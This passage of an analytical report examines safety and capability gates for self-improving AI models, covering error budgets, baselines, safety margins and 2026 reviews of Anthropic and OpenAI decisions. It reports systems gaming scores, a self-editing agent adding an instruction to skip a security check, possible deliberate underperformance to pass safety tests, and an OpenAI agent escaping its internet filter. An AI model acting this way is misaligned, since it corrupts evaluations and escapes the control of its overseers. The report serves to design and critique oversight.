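This figure is too high if the tests share a blind spot, because their errors then aren't independent. But a gate that misses a danger because of a blind spot will probably keep missing it. The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at one update. A system that can submit 20 slight variants of a rejected edit has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, so the gate has to count failed attempts too.

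The evaluator can divide a total error budget among the tests. Allowing each of the 50 tests a false-pass rate of 0.1% brings the overall chance of a false pass down to about 5%. If the number of tests isn't known in advance, test number $n$ can have a rate of $0.05/(n(n+1))$. These rates never add up to more than 5%, which limits the overall risk to 5% even if the tests aren't independent. *Statistical Gödel Machines* and Cai and colleagues both use budgets with a fixed total. ZayxShawn's gate does not, so its 5% holds for each edit but not for a whole run. With the shrinking rates, that gate would require 10 straight wins for the first edit, rising to 27 for the fiftieth.

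Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates what such strictness costs a gate that sorts updates into safe and unsafe. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves whose centres are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. If the gate may pass a share $\delta$ of unsafe updates, the largest share of safe ones it can pass is

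$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Delta\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta$ at 0.1% and $\Delta = 1$, the gate can pass only 1.8% of safe updates. With $\Delta = 3$ it can pass 46%, so a more informative test helps far more than moving the limit. Over a million steps with a total risk budget of 1 and $\Delta = 1$, the gate could accept at most about 87 safe updates. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a companion study, tried 18 kinds of classifying gate, and none kept the total risk bounded while continuing to accept improvements.

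Scrivens finds a way around the negative result through formal verification, a modern relative of the Gödel machine's proof. If the current weights leave a safety margin $m$, and behaviour can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the weights, then any update smaller than $m/L$ is safe. Such a gate on the small model GPT-2 accepted about 35% of safe updates with no false passes, assuming that the estimate of $L$ was right. But this method requires a mathematical definition of safety, and nobody has one for helping a novice make a weapon. The negative result also limits ordinary developers less than it might seem to, because they need to approve only a limited number of updates and can improve their tests along the way.

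### Drift from a moving baseline

If a gate limits only how much a model gains over its previous version, small gains can add up over the many edits a self-modifying loop makes. At one point per edit, 50 edits can raise a model's score on a dangerous skill by 50 points. If the evaluator instead keeps the starting version for comparison and allows a total gain of at most five points, the gate blocks the sixth edit.

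Comparing with a fixed version is also more precise than adding up the differences between successive versions. In the earlier example with 500 questions, the measured difference between two versions had a standard error of 1.6 points, which is too large to reliably detect a one-point change. The sum of 50 such differences, each from a fresh test, would have a standard error of about 11 points. Comparing the last version directly with the first on 500 questions gives a standard error of at most 4.5 points.

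A system's score can also rise while its ability declines. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three self-improving systems learn Gomoku, a board game in which five stones in a row win, and checked their moves in 1,756 fixed positions from real games. One of the systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own strategy code. Its third version handled 522 positions correctly that the first had got wrong and failed on 139 that the first had got right, so its share of acceptable moves rose from 49% to about 70%. Later versions mainly failed on positions that earlier ones had handled correctly, and the last version's share was 63%. The score that guided the process roughly doubled over the evolved versions, from 150 to 313.

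Evaluators who compared only the last version with the first would have seen a gain of 14 points and missed the recent decline. They therefore learn more by comparing each version with both its predecessor and the starting version on each task.

### How reuse wears out a test set

Each time a loop keeps an edit because of its score, the current version becomes a little better fitted to the questions used to score it. Suppose 50 versions of an agent all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each takes a test of 40 questions. If their scores vary independently, the best of them will score about 77% on average, but it will still average 60% on new questions. This overestimate shrinks as the test gets longer and grows as the loop tries more versions.

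The loop can also learn the test itself, as it did with the answer "A". Pu and colleagues cite a case in which the scores used to accept edits rose while correctness on outside questions fell. They also describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own improvement procedure. Researchers planted tasks that rewarded skipping a security check on internet connections, and the system added a standing instruction to skip it. Later versions inherited the instruction and produced insecure code on harmless tasks. This continued even after further rounds on a clean test, because replacing an overused or corrupted test doesn't undo the edits it already let through.

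Fresh questions for every round would solve the problem, but ZayxShawn points out that self-modifying systems rarely have a supply of them. An alternative that needs fewer questions is to use one set for the loop's daily decisions and keep a second set for occasional checks by someone else. Those checks should reveal as little as possible about the second set. A single pass or fail reveals at most one bit, while separate results for 500 questions can reveal 500 bits.

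### Why a safety gate has to work the other way

All the working loops in these studies use quality gates. A control test by Yin and colleagues shows most clearly how these differ from safety gates. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, the agent's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, and the alarm correctly did not go off because the loop was still working. If those had been hacking tasks, failing to flag that gain would have been a serious failure.

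Several of the methods carry over if the evaluator starts, as in the upper-bound test, by assuming that the update is too capable. Suppose the limit is a 20% success rate in a simulated attack. The evaluator can bet on failure, multiplying the stake by 1.2 after each failed attempt and by 0.2 after each success. If the true rate is 20% or more, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. The update passes if the stake reaches that level, which takes 17 failures in a row, or 26 failures if there has been one success. A test with a number of attempts fixed in advance would need 14 straight failures, so being able to stop or continue at any time requires three more attempts. If the evaluator runs out of time first, the gate halts the update.

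An evaluator could also use change-point estimates to find the round in which a dangerous skill began to rise, then return the system to the version before that round. Error budgets, a fixed baseline and protection of the gate from editing apply without any reversal.

The limit on VC dimension restricts how many patterns a system could fit. It does not work as a measure of danger, because training can make a model far more capable while its architecture, and therefore this limit, stays the same.

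A good quality gate also leaves fewer edits for the safety gate to test. In ZayxShawn's second experiment, the greedy gate would have sent 13 to 21 edits per run on to safety testing, while the stricter gate would have sent almost none. But the edits that remain are mostly real improvements, so they may be more likely than randomly chosen proposals to cross a danger threshold. If so, passing the safety gate is weaker evidence that an edit is safe.

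The theory of quality gates also assumes that a bad proposal is merely useless. If a system gains from passing a safety gate, that incentive favors edits that lower its score on dangerous tasks but leave the ability intact, even if the system doesn't plan them. The loop on LiveMath arrived at "answer A" because the score went up, and a loop that has to pass a safety gate could likewise arrive at an instruction to give up on anything that looks like a hacking exercise. Every statistical guarantee above would still hold for the measured score, but the score would no longer reflect the ability.

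Evaluators can make it harder for a system to underperform deliberately by running the dangerous tasks twice, once with the system as it stands and once in their own harness with all self-written prompts and notes removed, and using the higher score. This doesn't help if the system has trained the underperformance into its weights, so evaluators then need the checks for deliberate underperformance. They should also keep the test questions and the gate's code where the system can't read or change them.

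## Turning the measurements into a decision to stop

Each of the developer's measurements may be too low. To decide whether to stop, the developer needs an allowance for what the tests missed and a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear. People have mostly settled the unclear cases by judgment.

### A worked safety margin

Suppose a policy forbids further training once a model's time horizon reaches 100 hours, and tests put the new model at 20. Because of statistical error, the true figure could be twice as high. Better elicitation might raise it by another factor of 1.5. The next test is three months away, and on METR's trend horizons grow by a factor of 1.78 in that time. The highest horizon the developer has to reckon with is

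$$20 \times 2 \times 1.5 \times 1.78 \approx 107 \text{ hours}$$

So the gate must stop a model once it measures at a fifth of the threshold. The factors are illustrative but not extreme. The upper bound on Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about five times the best estimate, and raising the token cap alone multiplied AISI's stricter version of the time horizon by seven.

The stop condition is the highest reading at which work may continue. It is calculated by dividing the threshold by the three factors, and it depends heavily on how soon the next test comes.

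| Time to the next test | Growth factor | Highest plausible horizon of the 20-hour model | Highest reading that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.21 | 73 hours | 27.5 hours |
| 3 months | 1.78 | 107 hours | 18.7 hours |
| 6 months | 3.17 | 190 hours | 10.5 hours |

The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so they would barely pass with monthly tests and would fail with the other two schedules.

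On the same trend, horizons take almost nine months to grow from 18.7 hours to 100, so if the measurements were accurate, a margin this wide would make the developer stop almost nine months too early. This gives the developer a commercial reason to test more often and elicit more thoroughly, since both shrink the factors.

### Which factors to multiply

Multiplying all three factors can overstate the danger. If 2 and 1.5 are both worst cases, and the errors behind them are independent, they are unlikely to occur together. An evaluator can then combine them as statisticians combine independent errors, by adding the squares of their logarithms:

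$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 1.5)^2} \approx 2.23$$

The combined factor is 2.23 instead of 3, so the highest plausible horizon falls to about 79 hours and the model passes. The decision can therefore depend on a choice of method that few outsiders would notice.

The shortcut is wrong if 1.5 is the evaluators' best guess at the elicitation gap, because the factor then corrects a known bias and they should apply it in full before allowing for any error. The shortcut also fails if both errors share a cause. For example, a low token cap that cuts off the longest tasks could make both the measured horizon and its error range too low. Without good evidence that the errors are independent, full multiplication is safer.

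The growth factor applies when deciding whether training may continue until the next test. A finished model's weights no longer change, so a decision about releasing it needs a different factor, one that accounts for the better harnesses and cheaper computing that users will have later. If the developer publishes the weights, that factor has to cover years of these improvements.

Multiplication also works only on some scales. A time horizon of 20 hours can be doubled, but doubling a success rate of 60% gives an impossible 120%. An evaluator can instead double the odds of success from 1.5 to 3, which raises the success rate to 75%. On a capability index, the evaluator adds a margin in points, because each point already multiplies the odds. None of these factors accounts for a model deliberately underperforming.

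### Who has to prove what

How sure the developer should be depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false stop. If it is $R$ times as bad, and $p$ is the chance that the update has crossed the threshold, halting is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

A ratio of 19 means halting at a 5% chance, and a ratio of 99 means halting at a 1% chance. The customary 95% confidence level therefore roughly corresponds to treating a false pass as 19 times as bad as a false stop. That ratio seems low for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

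The burden of proof should fall on the developer, who has the model and the records, can pay for more tests, and profits if the update passes. If critics had to prove danger, a developer could get an update approved by doing few tests and publishing little about them. But once a model has solved nearly every task in a test, no developer can meet the burden with that test, and the rule becomes a ban on anything stronger. Some people would welcome a ban, but the policy should specify in advance whether an update may go ahead when the tests are inconclusive. Otherwise the people who want to release the model will decide at the last minute.

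### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 researchers

Anthropic had tests meant to rule out a higher risk level, defined by the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so they could no longer rule out that level. Anthropic relied instead on the judgment of 16 of its researchers, who said the model did not have that ability, and kept it at the lower risk level.

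METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Even if all 16 had said no and were a random sample, up to 17% of the company's researchers might have said yes. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked that a model could speed up AI research a great deal before it fully automated anyone's job.

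METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This evidence appeared only after the release, and METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's original report alone. The decision was probably right, but this evidence came too late to inform it. Outsiders also could not check much of the other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress.

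### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, in April 2026, a measurement did change a release. Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models, so it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. In June the company put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

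Epoch AI's outside review of June 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The measurement prompted the restriction, but Anthropic used its own judgment to decide how far to restrict the model and when a safer version could follow. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei later listed the delay among the costly things his company had done for safety.

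The jump also shows the limits of a margin based on average growth. If hacking ability grew at the same pace as METR's time horizons, seven months of progress would multiply it by about 3.8. The worked example allowed only a factor of 1.78 for growth, so a jump of that size would have used up the whole growth allowance and more than half of the margin left for error.

### OpenAI's pauses

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

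Reports from September support the statement. On September 20, an AI agent training on search tasks found a gap in the filter that restricted its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Five days after the escape, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this pause to the escape. ChatGPT stayed online. OpenAI said it would not restart the agent's training run, even though the run's rewards already penalised such escapes.

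凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that the escape exposed users' images and that other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as OpenAI's second pause in three months. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the earlier pause also followed the escape of an unreleased model.

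In both cases people stopped because of an incident, and no capability score had reached a limit. People may act on an incident because it is harder to dispute than a test result. But an incident happens only once the model has done something it should not have been able to do, and a more capable model might do serious damage the first time.

OpenAI's capability gate did operate once that summer, with a milder result. On August 7, OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure computing environments after preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities as defined in the company's Preparedness Framework. It released Astra on September 3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after the move, the share of chips going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about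 85% of the freed chips. A gate that stops one model may therefore slow a company very little, and the freed chips may go to updates that nobody has tested as thoroughly.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They ran no tests of their own and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

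Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

This review appeared about three months after the date it assessed, and no release depended on it. It is still relevant to a capability gate because if a model is considered safe mainly for its limited ability, each update that adds ability weakens the argument that it is safe. The developer needs to know by how much.

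### METR's November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. The main public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's capability index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

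Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

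Access to unreleased models made a large difference. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models rule that out. Expert judgment had not been a good substitute either, since Ryan Greenblatt, lead author on the password-locking study, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

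Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material. It wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

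METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the findings with Anthropic's own threshold, a doubled rate of progress. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

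A reading of 1.97 against a limit of 2 passes only if the margin is almost zero. Any of the allowances in the worked example would have required a stop. The decision was therefore based on judgment, although it appeared to be based on a number. Anthropic chose the threshold, which it had updated since its previous report, then made the measurement and decided what to tell the public.

### Kaplan's set of measures and Pachocki's common limits

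Because pretraining loss has weaknesses as a measure, Jared Kaplan proposes using several measures together. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them as general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan wants above all to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The speed-up of research is the most direct measure of recursive self-improvement, but METR's figures for that speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

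A developer who uses several measures has to decide how to combine them. Averaging would be a mistake, because a modest score for general capability could offset a dangerously high score for evading monitors. Stopping when any one measure exceeds its limit avoids this problem but blocks more harmless updates. If each of three independent measures wrongly stops 5% of harmless updates, together they stop about 14%. That rate seems acceptable, given how differently the three measures could fail.

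Pachocki's idea of common limits is simpler. Developers would not cross them until they could monitor their models better. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review in December. Shared limits are attractive mainly because they would protect a cautious company from falling behind a careless one, which no private policy can do. However, Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman, in their statement supporting the idea, do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

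The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Each company would measure itself on its own private code, and neither of OpenAI's November essays mentions outside checks, while Kaplan's does. But Pachocki isn't opposed to outside checks. The Next Web reported that in September he called for safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce.

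The two proposals are more compatible than the argument over loss suggests. A common limit could apply to Kaplan's measures as well as to loss, and Kaplan has offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Neither Kaplan nor OpenAI has yet published a number at which a company would have to stop.

### Assessors inside the companies

Both proposals need someone to check the measurements. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could examine training as well as finished models. Outsiders can also assess several rival companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

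The case for placing evaluators inside AI companies is that tests at the end of development come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. That breach arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot see by testing the model alone.

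Experts disagree about what the assessors should do there. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results, much as auditors do in other industries. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is premature because companies' claims are still too vague to prove or disprove. She proposes that assessors investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists without a stake in the industry could contribute, and everyone could judge the quality of the assessors' work.

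The disagreement is smaller for capability gates than for the wider question of losing control of AI. An assessor can test a claim such as "the horizon is below 18.7 hours in this harness with this many tokens". There is not yet a comparable test for whether a model would try to undermine its developer, so Cotra's approach suits that question better.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR shares a research centre with employees of AI companies, and it says some of its staff have strong social ties to them. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task. Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants METR, whereas a bank can't remove the supervisors whom regulators place inside it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to those supervisors.

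METR criticised Anthropic's February report in May, before Gyges wrote, and criticised the company again in October, which counts against the idea that METR is too friendly to find fault. The objection about authority still stands, because METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a threshold but could only publish that view. An outside assessment can stop a developer only if someone else has the power to act on it. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would, if passed, give the government that power by letting it block risky training.

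### Whether a flawed gate is better than none

Flawed gates have already done some good. The restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders about two months to repair software before a model of its class went on general sale. OpenAI moved Astra to a safer environment on preliminary evidence. Amodei attributes his company's strong safeguards against biological misuse partly to worrying results in uplift trials. Written thresholds also help critics hold companies to account. METR could say that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold only because Anthropic had set one, at a factor of two.

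The opposing argument is that a gate can make people feel safe without making them safe. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to play the role that companies and governments expected of them. Developers may also drop their commitments to stop just when those commitments start to matter. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the third version of its policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, but to a critic, a rule that can be adjusted to fit any measurement does not commit a developer to stopping.

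How much a gate reduces harm depends on what the developer does after an update passes. A gate that catches half of all dangerous updates halves the expected harm if nothing else changes. But if the developer responds to passes by dropping other safeguards, and each missed update then does twice as much damage, the expected harm is the same as it would be without the gate. If each does three times as much damage, the expected harm is higher than without the gate. The developer can avoid this by adding safeguards after a bad result but never removing them because of a good one. However, that gives up much of the reason for testing, which was to avoid putting unnecessary safeguards on harmless models.
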